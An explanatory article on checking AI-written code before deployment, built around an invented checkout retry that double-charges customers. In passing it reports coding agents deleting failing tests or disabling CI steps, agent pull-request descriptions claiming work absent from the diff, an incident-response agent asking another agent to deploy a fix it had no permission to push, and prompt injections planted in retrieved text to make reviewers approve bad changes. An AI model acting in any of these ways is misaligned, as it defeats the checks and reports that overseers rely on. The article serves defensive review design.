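# Checking AI-written code before deployment: staging runs, operational context and change reports

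## From an agent's pull request to production

Software teams keep a product's code in a repository, a shared store that holds every file and the history of its edits. One version in the repository is the main code, which the team uses to build the program its customers use. On most teams nobody edits the main code directly. A programmer edits a copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for checks and approval before it joins the main code. The pull request contains a short description of the change's purpose and a view of the added and deleted lines, called the diff. The team can then compare the base version, which is the code before the change, with the head version, which is the code with the change applied.

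Opening a pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of every proposed change. A server fetches the head version, compiles it and runs the project's tests, each of which feeds known inputs to part of the code and compares the output with the expected result. Most of these tests were written before the change and mainly catch regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. If everything passes, a green mark appears on the pull request; a red mark usually blocks it. A green mark means that the program builds and no test failed, but the change may still have faults that the tests don't cover.

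Next a colleague reads the diff, asks for corrections and approves it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, review the code of their coding agent, Claude Code. They do this to find faults before release and to spread knowledge of the code through the team, which helps when something breaks and a person who did not write it has to repair it.

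Merging adds the change to the main code. Other changes have often been merged since CI ran, and two changes that pass the checks separately can fail together. Busy teams therefore use a merge queue, which runs the checks again on the newest main code with the change applied. A merged change doesn't have to go to production, the systems that serve real users, right away. On the Claude Code team, a change typically goes behind a flag, a switch that turns code on or off without a new release, and employees use it first. A gradual release follows, in which a few users or machines get the new version and the team extends it to more only if measurements stay normal.

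A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, edit them and run commands. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words. The agent looks for the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages, tries again and opens a pull request, often writing the description as well. In Wang's account, a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context before the pull request exists, and more agents look for bugs and security holes once it is open. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a guide from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, reports that more than one in five reviews there involve an agent. It also warns that some agents, when their changes fail CI, delete the failing test or disable the step that runs it.

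### More changes than people can read

This arrangement works as long as writing a change takes much longer than reading one. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days, with every line written by the agent. That is nearly nine a day from one person, and a colleague would once have spent part of a morning reviewing each one.

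GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to above 40%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), published the same day as GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a lower GitHub figure for June, when agents opened a little over 17 million pull requests a month. That figure cannot belong to the same series; GitHub probably counts drafting a change and opening the pull request as separate events. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked for traces of agents in commits, the saved sets of edits that make up a pull request. In the projects it followed, the agents' share rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The level depends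 heavily on the definition, but both shares rose.

Growth is faster inside a company that builds such agents. Anthropic (2026) reports that its main repository received about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges on a weekday in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th, so 30,000 looks more like a record day than a monthly average. Even 17,000 is roughly seventeen times the January level.

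GitHub's guide lays out a ten-minute routine for reading an agent's pull request. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 changes in a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours each. A change would also land about every three seconds, so about 200 other changes would join the main code during a ten-minute CI run. Anthropic says source control, builds and CI are now its bottleneck, and it replaced its version control system for that reason.

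An agent's change doesn't seem to take less effort to review, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code by people. However, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had either no recorded review or reviews by agents only. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a lower figure, about six in ten without a human review record. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so both figures overstate how much went unread, by an amount the records don't show.

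Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, examined 387 agent-written pull requests that changed build code, the scripts that control how a program compiles and which outside libraries it fetches. Developers merged 238 of them (61.4%), in most cases (the paper gives no count) immediately after the automated checks passed and without further edits by a human reviewer. Many of the changes were small, such as a new version number for a library, and for those a quick merge is defensible.

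The same study used a static analyser, a program that inspects code without executing it, to check 945 build files before and after the agents' edits. New quality problems appeared in 66 files and old ones disappeared from 31. The most frequent new problem, 97 cases out of 364, was a wildcard in place of a library's version number, which makes the build fetch whatever version matches. Such a build can pass CI today and produce a different program next month. These problems are warning signs, and the counts don't measure how often builds actually fail, but passing CI on the day of the merge is poor evidence that the problems are absent.

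If agents' work were nearly always right, merging code as soon as its automated checks pass would be a sensible way to save effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's own agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cautions that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the gain. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a failure rate of 75% for complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

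Fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks were completed without human help, and someone had to find out which ones. These were research tasks in one laboratory, so they are an imperfect guide to pull requests in an ordinary company, and a task that needed human help is not the same as a faulty change.

Even if the fault rate per change stays steady, more changes lead to more failures. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the software company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 while agents came to write at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents grew roughly in line with the changes. By that account the code did not get worse, but the engineers on duty had more failures to deal with.

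Some projects have responded by limiting incoming pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes how Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, and how GitHub now lets maintainers cap open pull requests from outsiders or disable pull requests altogether. Such limits are less useful to a company whose own staff direct the agents. It can hire people to review the changes, accept more faults, or have machines gather enough evidence about each change that people need to read only some of them. Wang describes a team that has gone far with the third approach, using a classifier to decide how many people, if any, must approve a change.

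### A retry that charges twice

A single change best shows how hard it is to gather that evidence. The following example is invented, but the kind of fault it contains is familiar.

An online shop runs a checkout service, the program that handles the last step of a purchase. Checkout sends a request over the network to a separate payment service, which charges the customer's card and sends back a reply. If no reply arrives within three seconds, checkout stops waiting (this is a timeout) and the customer sees an error page. Too many customers leave at that point. An engineer asks a coding agent to make checkout try the payment once more after a timeout before it displays the error. The agent's diff is short:

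```
 def pay(order):
-    return payments.charge(order.card, order.total, timeout=3)
+    try:
+        return payments.charge(order.card, order.total, timeout=3)
+    except Timeout:
+        return payments.charge(order.card, order.total, timeout=3)
```

The agent also adds a test in which a small stand-in for the payment service ignores the first call and accepts the second. The test checks that the order goes through. It fails on the base version and passes on the head version, as it should, and every older test passes. According to the pull request's description, fewer purchases will fail.

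The fault is that the new code sends the charge again after any timeout. A timeout means only that checkout received no reply in time. The request may have been lost on its way to the payment service, in which case the card hasn't been charged and a second attempt is right. Or the payment service may have charged the card, but its reply was lost or arrived after four seconds instead of three. Checkout can't distinguish the two cases, so in the second, a customer who bought shoes for 40 euros pays 80. The shop's own database shows one order and one successful payment, so the customer will probably be the first to notice the error, on a bank statement.

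Suppose the shop takes 50,000 orders a day, one payment call in a thousand times out, and in a fifth of those the charge had gone through. That makes ten double charges a day, too few to stand out on a graph of total sales. When the payment service is slow, many more replies arrive late after a successful charge, so the number of double charges rises.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that checkout attaches to both attempts so that the payment service recognises the repeat and returns the result of the first charge instead of charging again. The diff doesn't show whether this shop's payment service accepts such keys, or whether the shop refunded several hundred customers after a similar mistake two years ago. GitHub's guide describes a coding agent as a contributor with "zero context about your incident history", and a hurried reviewer may have little more. An engineer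 who remembered such refunds would stop at the second `charge` within a minute, but one with forty other pull requests waiting could miss it because the change is only a few tidy lines and the checks pass.

### Three questions and the parts of a pipeline

Checks on a change can bear on three separate questions, and the payment retry gets a different answer to each.

*Does the code run?* It does. It compiles, the service starts and the tests finish. CI settles this cheaply, for any number of changes.

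The change does what the task literally asks, since checkout tries once more after a timeout. The engineer also wanted customers to be charged only once, but took that for granted and didn't write it down. A checker that has only the wording of the task will approve the change, and a test that the agent derived from the same wording will pass. Code that passes its tests but is still wrong often results from requirements that nobody wrote down.

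*Is it safe to release here and now?* The answer depends on facts about the running system, which a checker has to collect. This change is not safe here, but the same lines would do no harm in a shop whose payment service already discards a repeated charge for the same order. Timing also matters, because a release on a quiet morning, with the author available and a flag to switch the retry off, puts fewer customers at risk than one just before a sale.

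A pipeline that goes beyond CI collects those facts, produces further evidence by running the change, and puts the result before whoever decides. Its parts, in the order in which a change usually meets them:

| Part | Receives | Hands on | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context collection | The pull request and the task behind it | Operational context, meaning what a checker must know beyond the changed lines: purpose, dependencies, owners, settings, past incidents, live behaviour | What was asked; safety here and now |
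| Tests for the change | Base version, head version, task, context | Results on both versions, and the changed lines that no test ran | Whether it runs; what was asked |
| Staging environment, a running copy of the system or of part of it, apart from real users | The head version and realistic settings | Logs, errors and measurements from the running service | Whether it runs; safety here and now |
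| Simulated services and traffic replay | Imitations of services such as payment; recorded real requests | Behaviour when those services fail; differences between old and new answers | Safety here and now |
| Judge model, a language model that assesses the change | Diff, task, context, results so far | A verdict with reasons | What was asked |
| Validation report | Everything above | One document on what the change does, what the pipeline checked and found, and what it left unchecked | All three |
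| Merge decision | The report and the change's risk tier, a class of changes that must pass the same checks and approvals | A merge, a return to the agent, or a referral to a person | All three |
| Gradual release | The merged version | Live measurements, then a wider release or a retreat; any incident becomes context for later changes | Safety here and now |

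## Collecting the operational context of a change

Most of what a checker needs to know about the payment retry is outside its diff. People on the team know some of it, and the rest is spread across an issue tracker, several repositories, a settings service, an archive of incident reports and the monitoring system. Context collection means finding this information and passing it to the later checks.

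One source of context is the trajectory of the agent that wrote the change, the full record of what it read, ran, edited and abandoned. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) compare that record with eleven things reviewers want to know about a change, including its rationale, its impact and whether a better alternative exists. They judge that a trajectory fully shows only one of the eleven, which is the agent, model and prompt that produced the change. It shows most of the others in part, and contains nothing on who in the team has the relevant expertise. They have not yet tested this assessment on reviewers.

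### What the change was for

The request is usually in an issue, an entry in the project's tracker that describes a bug or a wanted feature. If the pull request links to its issue, a program can fetch the text, the discussion and any acceptance criteria, but the link is often missing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 34% of pull-request descriptions were empty and another in which 34.3% of pull requests had no link to an issue. The paper proposes an agent that searches the tracker with terms from the diff, the branch name and the description, and links the best match if it scores above a threshold. If no issue scores high enough, the agent writes a new one. That step is risky because a request reconstructed from the code will match what the code does, including its mistakes.

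The judge model and the tests for the change both depend on the request, since they compare what the code does with what someone wanted. The agent's own description of the change is a poor substitute for the request. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch was a description of work that was missing from the diff.

An agent can also misread the request it was given. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, a Salesforce article, Pandey describes an agent that misinterprets an ambiguous requirement early on and builds everything else consistently on the mistake. The tests confirm the agent's reading, the reviewer approves, and the error reaches production. Pandey's team now requires a written specification before any code, listing assumptions, open questions, success criteria and failure conditions.

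At first the agents sent nearly every open question to an engineer. The team then separated lookups, which can be answered from the code, documents or history, from judgments, which a person has to make. For a control that removes the link between a property on a screen and its data, the agents resolved all the lookups and asked a person only whether removing the link should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it. This is one success, reported by the people who built the workflow, but the division fits the payment retry well. Whether the payment service accepts idempotency keys is a lookup. The engineer who asked for the retry never made the judgment about what customers should see when checkout can't tell whether a charge went through.

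Human reviewers also lose time when they don't know the intent of a change. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed a July 2025 survey that asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want help from AI. Of the 155 who wrote substantive answers about quality and risk, about 36 (23.2%) wanted an assistant that understands the codebase well enough to give useful feedback on a pull request. They reported that in large pull requests they spent most of their time reconstructing the intent and tracing which interfaces were at risk before they could evaluate anything. These are impressions from one company, and nobody timed the reviews. The developers also made it a condition that the assistant abort rather than guess when the intent is ambiguous.

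### Dependencies, owners and settings

A dependency graph records which parts of a system use which others. Within one repository, a program can build the graph by parsing the code. For example, it can start at the function `pay`, find every function that calls it, and then find the callers of those functions. The reviewing agent in *OpenCodeReview* (2026) has a small, fixed set of tools for such searches, each with a limit on how much text it returns. The agent can use them to read the code around a changed function, find a definition or a test, trace the callers of a changed interface, and see how the change interacts with concurrent modifications.

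In the Microsoft survey, 18.4% of the 353 developers who answered about development work wanted a permanently maintained map of this kind, where they could ask questions such as "what breaks if I touch this?" The need seems to depend on scale. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that references in review comments to existing code outside the change are associated with repository size, for both agents' and people's pull requests.

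Parsing code doesn't reveal dependencies between services that call each other over a network. If checkout and the payment service are in separate repositories, a pipeline needs a service catalogue or traces of real requests to detect that one depends on the other. These dependencies determine which tests to run and which services to include in the staging environment. The pipeline might find, for example, that the shop's mobile app also resends a failed checkout request. If the app tries twice, and checkout tries twice each time, the customer could be charged four times.

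Many repositories contain an ownership file that assigns each folder to a person or team. Where it is missing or out of date, the history of edits and reviews shows who knows the code, and Kamalı and colleagues propose combining that history with current workloads to suggest reviewers. Owners approve changes and can also answer questions when a lookup fails. The retry change edits only checkout's folder, so the ownership file points to the checkout team, but the payment team knows what happens to a repeated charge. A pipeline finds the payment team only if it first follows the dependency from checkout to payment and then looks up the owner there.

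Settings should be read from the live system, because the repository often holds only the defaults. Kamalı and colleagues classify a small diff that alters a default timeout as a high-impact change, since many modules may rely on the value. The effect of checkout's three-second timeout depends on the payment service's own timeout. If that service keeps trying the bank for ten seconds, a charge can succeed several seconds after checkout has given up, and a staging environment with a shorter setting would not show this.

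Feature flag settings also affect what runs. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes the agent that responds first to the company's CI failures. After a message one evening that about 44 tests of a new service weren't running, the agent traced the problem to a flag that someone had turned on that morning.

### Incidents, measurements and other releases

Anthropic's on-call agent keeps its incident history in a plain text file. After each incident it adds what happened, the cause, the fix and anything worth remembering, and it reads the file before every new investigation. If a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the agent's standing instructions. A company with thousands of reports can't give them all to a model, so it needs a search step to select a few. Past incidents are mainly a source of test cases, but they can also be used in a risk score for the change.

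To collect logs and metrics, a coordinating agent starts several others that each query one source, such as the dashboards, the log store or the paging system, and then combines their findings into a report. The history file includes a lesson the agent recorded after its builder had theorised from a settings file before checking the data: "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did." The first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. That is quick for an outage but a long time to hold up every pull request, so a pipeline would probably run a few fixed queries for ordinary changes and the open-ended search only for risky ones.

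Two queries would be enough for the payment retry. One finds the day's timeouts in checkout's log, and the other matches those orders against the payment service's log to find the ten or so that ended in a charge. Those customers currently see an error page even though the shop has charged them. With the retry in place they would pay twice, and the logs contain the evidence for this before anyone merges the change. The same measurements provide a realistic rate of late replies for the staging run and a baseline for a gradual release.

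Information about other releases comes from the merge queue and the deployment system. It affects when to release a change and which versions of neighbouring services to run in staging. If the payment team were switching to a new bank connection in the same week, slow replies would become more common, and so would double charges. At Anthropic, another agent compiles queue statistics, build measurements, deployment delays and open incidents into a public report, which engineers consult when deciding whether to hold their merges. Of the 155 developers in the quality and risk part of the Microsoft survey, 11.6% wanted a tool that combines signals from rollouts, live measurements and earlier incidents, because each signal looks harmless alone.

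### Anthropic's index and a design with four analyses

Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes a review that takes place before anyone writes the code. At first, a Claude model in a web application read a project's design document, compared it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and suggested safeguards. The security team then connected the application to an internal index of company-wide policies, past decisions and related systems, so that reviews could draw on facts the project team had left out of the document. Clinton says this saved most of the application security team's time. Once the security team trusted the assessments, it let project teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough. Clinton reports no error rate for those ratings, and the time saved doesn't show that the reviews miss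 fewer risks.

When a pull request opens at Anthropic, several review agents read it, each with a narrow focus. They bring in past incidents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has grown from 16% to 54%, but Clinton links the rise to a rule that agents must prove their findings, so it can't be credited to the incident records. Anthropic also estimates that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Agents that can look up those incidents have an unfair advantage in this test unless the team hid the records first.

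Kamalı and colleagues would divide the work by the kind of analysis. Their proposal, which they have not built, gives four agents separate tasks:

- **Alignment.** The agent compares the pull request with its issue and places it in one of four classes: it matches exactly, it contains unrelated changes, it leaves something out, or both of the last two.
- **Bug proneness.** The agent estimates the chance of a defect from the history of the files, including how often they change and how often they have failed.
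- **Impact.** The agent traces effects on other modules, interfaces and operations.
- **Runtime behaviour.** The agent runs the code in isolation before and after the change and collects logs, traces and screenshots.

A fifth agent merges the four reports and shows where they contradict each other. The reports on the payment retry, for example, would conflict. The alignment agent would probably call the change an exact match because it does what the issue asks, while the impact agent should flag that it changes how checkout calls a service that moves money. The runtime agent would find the double charge only if its simulated payment service sometimes loses a reply.

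### How much context helps

Many teams describe their repository and its rules to coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help agents complete tasks in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written a context file, and added the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a standard set from popular projects without context files. Four agents attempted every task without a context file and with one generated by a language model. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

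| Context file | Tasks | Success rate, against no file | p-value | Cost, against no file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench Lite | 0.5% lower | 0.87 | 20% higher |
| Generated by a model | New tasks | 2% lower | 0.37 | 23% higher |
| Written by developers | New tasks | 2.4% higher | 0.21 | Up to 19% higher |

None of these differences in success is statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Agents given the files ran more tests, read more code and used the tools the files named. For example, they used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the repository did not lead them to the relevant files any sooner. Context files therefore seem useful for stating rules but not for describing the repository's layout. A rule requiring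 an idempotency key on every repeated charge might well have changed the agent's diff, but the experiment would not have detected the benefit unless a test happened to cover it.

Models that review code need more than the diff. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experienced engineers verified 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests and marked the context each one required. The changed block was not enough for 751 of the comments, and 233 needed material from elsewhere in the repository. Yet adding the three code snippets closest in meaning to the change moved the combined score for precision and recall by less than one point for all five models. Letting the models search for context had a larger effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an agent, the share of its comments that were correct rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but the share of known problems it found fell from 42.9% to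 10.1%. The other four models also found far fewer problems as agents.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that adding context made models' reviews worse. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests with three fixed prompts: the diff and a summary, those plus surrounding code, and all of that plus outlines of the tests. All eight scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the leanest, and Kumar advises giving models the diff alone. However, the longest prompt had only about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 500 more than the shortest. Pull requests in the collection add 218 lines on average, which would nearly fill such a prompt. The models could not retrieve more context, and some, such as GPT-4o, were already old. The result is a good reason not to paste in excerpts indiscriminately, but it is weak evidence about current agents that can open the files they need.

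The benefit of added context also depends on the review task. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), giving the model neighbouring code and similar past changes raised its score by 3.76 percentage points when it listed all the issues it saw, and by 1.16 points when it had to pick the main one.

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent of these experiments, using review agents that could inspect the whole repository. They collected 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks, together with the trajectories of the agents that wrote them. Reviewers with only the diff and the repository found 23.03% of the reference problems. Access to the full trajectory raised this share to 25.87% overall, but lowered it in two of the six combinations of coding model and review tool. The reviewers'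 searches returned only about a tenth of the trajectory's text.

Recall improved when the reviewer got less material, reaching 29.03% with only the written messages and not the commands or their output. It was highest, at 30.35%, when the reviewer first turned the trajectory into a short map of questions. Each question was tied to a recorded event, a place in the code, a possible counterexample and a check to run. For the 51 problems that explained an actual test failure, the map raised recall from 22.90% to 40.40%.

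These results call for caution for two reasons. The diff-only reviewers also lacked the original task description, so some of the gain may come from knowing the request. And one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the reference comments, performed the reviews and decided which comments matched. Even so, the better results came from context that gave the reviewer something specific to verify, so a retrieval step should probably aim to find that kind of context rather than to be complete.

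### Stale documents and planted instructions

Documents go out of date without anyone noticing. Developers in the Microsoft survey complained that documentation drifts from the code until it misleads them, and they wanted any tool that explains past decisions to show the date and origin of its sources. Clinton lists stale skills (the written instructions an agent loads for a type of task) among the faults that would degrade Anthropic's whole arrangement. Agents tend to follow these files, so an outdated rule in one can do more damage than an outdated manual that nobody opens.

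Suppose a page on the shop's internal wiki states that the payment service discards repeated charges, which was true of a provider the shop stopped using three years ago. A checker that retrieves the page would treat the question as settled and approve the retry, whereas a checker without the page would still have an open question. A date on the page helps a little, but it is better to test the claim by sending the same charge twice to the current provider's test system.

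Retrieved text can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in the hope that a model will read it and obey the instructions in it. The planted text might be in a stranger's pull-request description, a comment on an issue, the documentation of an outside library or a log line that repeats what a customer typed into a form. A sentence claiming that the payment team has already approved all retries could be enough to stop the model from raising an objection.

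Anthropic's coding agents run on remote machines that can reach only approved network addresses, so there are few places an injected instruction could make them send stolen data. This limit doesn't prevent an injected instruction from misleading a reviewer into approving a bad change. To guard against that, Clinton relies partly on several reviewers, since one can catch what a compromised one lets through, but reviewers that retrieve the same poisoned document could all be misled. Clinton gives no figures on how often such attacks succeed.

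An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. After a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent, which had no permission to deploy code, asked another Claude agent that could write code to push a fix. A human review step caught the request. Clinton concluded that the limits belong on access and actions rather than in the model's instructions. An agent that reads logs and outsiders' comments to collect context should therefore be unable to merge, deploy or switch off a check.

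### An old incident adds a test case

The shop's archive contains a report on the double charges of two years ago. A network fault had cut off replies from the payment service, and a nightly job resubmitted every charge that lacked a confirmation. The report recommends that any code repeating a charge send an idempotency key.

A keyword search could easily miss this report. The diff contains the words `charge` and `Timeout`, while the report's title speaks of customers billed twice by a nightly job. A search restricted to incidents involving the payment service, which the dependency graph identifies, and ranked by similarity of meaning has a much better chance. The pipeline then passes on the mechanism described in the report, a charge that succeeded although its reply never arrived, and the test plan gains a third row:

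| Case | What the stand-in payment service does | Required result | Where the case comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost | Ignores the first call, accepts the second | The order goes through with one charge | The agent's own test |
| No answer at all | Ignores both calls | An error page and no charge | The wording of the request |
| Reply lost | Records the first charge but sends no reply, then accepts a second call | No more than one charge | The incident report |

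The base version passes the "reply lost" case because it charges once and shows an error. The head version charges twice and fails, so the retry caused a regression that no existing test covered. The agent can now add an idempotency key and try again. The stand-in must treat keys exactly as the real payment service does, or the corrected change could pass this test and still charge customers twice.

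## Tests written for one change

The pipeline starts with the tests that checkout already has. A small service can run all of them on every change, but a large system often can't. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) studied three test suites that each take several hours when the tests run one after another: about 6,000 tests for BMW's driving software, about 2,500 for the code-quality platform Teamscale, and about 17,000 for GitLab, a software development platform. Teams shorten the wait by running only the tests relevant to a change (selection), or by running every test but starting with those most likely to fail (prioritisation).

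Teams can estimate which tests are relevant to a change from a build graph, which records the files each test depends on, or from coverage records, which list the lines each test ran last time. Both are hard to maintain in systems that mix languages or span a network, so some teams train a model to score every test against the change. Such models usually learn from past failures, but Jungwirth and colleagues trained theirs on which code and tests developers had edited in the same commit.

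A ranking scores close to 1 when the failing tests come first, and a random order averages about 0.5. On the three projects, the model trained on edits scored between 0.86 and 0.91, and one trained on failures scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model trained on edits needs no archive of test results, and its best cases were those with few archived results. In the evaluation, 39% of the failing tests had no recorded earlier failure.

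Test selection doesn't help if it skips the test that would reveal the fault. In the two BMW commits where the edit-trained model did worse than chance, the failing test covered a large part of the code and almost never changed, so the model had little to learn from. Selection could also skip a test of a whole purchase, from basket to receipt, when only `pay` changes. Teams that select tests would therefore benefit from also running the full suite, perhaps once a night.

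### Failures the change did not cause

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as flaky if, over n runs, it passes at least once and fails, crashes or times out at least once. CI normally runs a test only once, which can't reveal flakiness.

Jungwirth and colleagues cite a Google finding that flaky tests caused up to 84% of switches from passing to failing. In JabRef, an open-source reference manager, they found that more than 90% of 1,065 test failures were flaky. The share depends on what researchers count. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a study of the CI service Travis in which 18% of test-suite runs failed and only 13% of those failures were flaky.

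Developers usually respond to a flaky failure by running the build again. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects. After excluding builds that had only waited for a maintainer's approval, they had 52,610 that developers had rerun. Of these, 67.73% contained a job that both passed and failed on unchanged code. Developers rerun the builds they already suspect, so this percentage does not apply to all failures. One rerun is often not enough, since 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one before the result changed. The median wait for a final result was two hours, compared with two minutes for builds that nobody reran. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial estimate that flaky tests take at least 2.5% of developers' productive time. A coding agent may also mistake a random failure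 for its own error and change correct code.

Other failures recur on every run but are caused by something other than the change being tested, such as a fault that an earlier change left in the main code. All 25 GitLab commits on which the edit-trained model did worse than chance had failures of this kind. A rerun can't distinguish these failures from ones the change caused, but running the test on the base version can, because the test fails there too.

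### Fail-to-pass tests and patch coverage

Running one test on both versions has four possible outcomes:

| Base version | Head version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The test detects no difference |
| Fail | Pass | The change supplies something the test requires |
| Pass | Fail | A regression, or an intended change that makes the test out of date |
| Fail | Fail | An older fault, or a broken test |

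A fail-to-pass test fails on the base version of the code and passes on the head version. It is therefore sensitive to the change, but sometimes for a trivial reason. Kitsios, Castelluccio and Bacchelli (2025), in *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing*, give the example of a patch that imports a new name and a test that checks only whether the name exists. Their tool, BLAST, combines a language model with Pynguin, a program that evolves random tests to cover more code. Of 13 fail-to-pass tests from Pynguin, 10 reproduced the issue, as did all 50 in a sample written by the language model.

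*Change And Cover* (Zhou, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) defines patch coverage as the share of changed executable lines that the tests run, excluding comments, blank lines and test files. A test can run every changed line without checking anything, so full patch coverage doesn't mean the tests would catch a wrong result.

### A retry test that misses the double charge

The payment retry adds four executable lines: `try`, the first charge, `except Timeout` and the second charge. In checkout's older tests the payment service always answers, so they run only the first two lines, and patch coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The agent's test covers the rest:

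```python
class FakePayments:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls = 0
        self.charges = []

    def charge(self, card, total, timeout):
        self.calls += 1
        if self.calls == 1:
            raise Timeout()            # nothing charged
        self.charges.append(total)
        return "paid"

def test_retry_after_timeout(monkeypatch):
    fake = FakePayments()
    monkeypatch.setattr(checkout, "payments", fake)
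    order = Order(card="test-card", total=40)
    assert checkout.pay(order) == "paid"
    assert fake.charges == [40]
```

The test fails on the base version, where `pay` stops at the first timeout, and passes on the head version, so it is a fail-to-pass test. It also runs all four new lines, so patch coverage reaches 100%.

The last assertion even looks like a guard against double charges. But the fake service raises the timeout before it records anything, so it can imitate only a request that never arrived. Moving one line gives it the other kind of timeout:

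```python
        self.calls += 1
        self.charges.append(total)     # the charge succeeds
        if self.calls == 1:
            raise Timeout()            # but the reply is lost
        return "paid"
```

This is the lost-reply case from the incident report. A test that allows at most one charge passes on the base version and fails on the head version. The result depends on how the fake service fails, which the agent chose when it wrote the test. Patch coverage is 100% with either fake, so it can't distinguish them.

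### ADAPT and its feedback loop

Many changes arrive with no new test at all. Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026), in *ADAPT*, cite an analysis of 160 popular repositories in which, on average, 63% of merged pull requests that touched production code touched no test file. Their system, published in November, has an agent write the missing tests:

1. The agent reads the diff, the changed functions and the project's existing tests, from which it learns the local conventions. It may use only imports that already appear in those tests, which reduces references to modules that don't exist.
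2. It writes its tests in new files. It may not edit the program or the old tests, so it can't meet the target by altering the code.
3. A verification tool copies the new tests to a separate workspace and runs them on the head version and then on the base version. The agent receives the full output of both runs.
4. If no test passes on the head version, the tool reports that first. The agent usually rereads the new code and corrects its set-up or its expected values.
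5. If tests pass on the head version but none of them fails on the base version, the tool reports that they are too general. The agent then tightens an assertion or picks inputs closer to the change.
6. Once at least one test is fail-to-pass, the tool reruns the fail-to-pass tests and lists the changed lines they did not reach. The agent adds tests until the list is empty or it runs out of steps.

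One case was a change to SymPy, a mathematics library that gave a wrong answer when it compared 0.0 for equality. The agent's first test didn't run on the head version. After repairs, it passed on both versions. It failed on the old code only after the agent changed the assertion to check the corrected comparison.

Haratian and colleagues tested ADAPT on 426 pull requests from 12 Python projects. With GPT-4o, it produced a fail-to-pass test for 62.0% of them, compared with 35.4% for BLAST using the same model. With the newer GPT-5-mini, the rate was 89.9%, at about four cents per pull request, and 39 of the 43 remaining runs reached the time limit. The comparison with BLAST did not equalize effort, because ADAPT can take 50 steps, whereas BLAST makes two model queries and one search. ADAPT's advantage comes from repeated attempts, since only 14.8% of the tests that the two models submitted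 to the tool were fail-to-pass.

On 137 other pull requests, ADAPT's fail-to-pass tests covered every changed line in 83.9% of cases. ChaCo, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built to cover lines the existing tests miss, reached its own full-coverage target in 79.6%. ADAPT alone succeeded on 22 of these pull requests and ChaCo alone on 16, so the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. ADAPT was clearly faster, averaging 17 minutes to ChaCo's 57.

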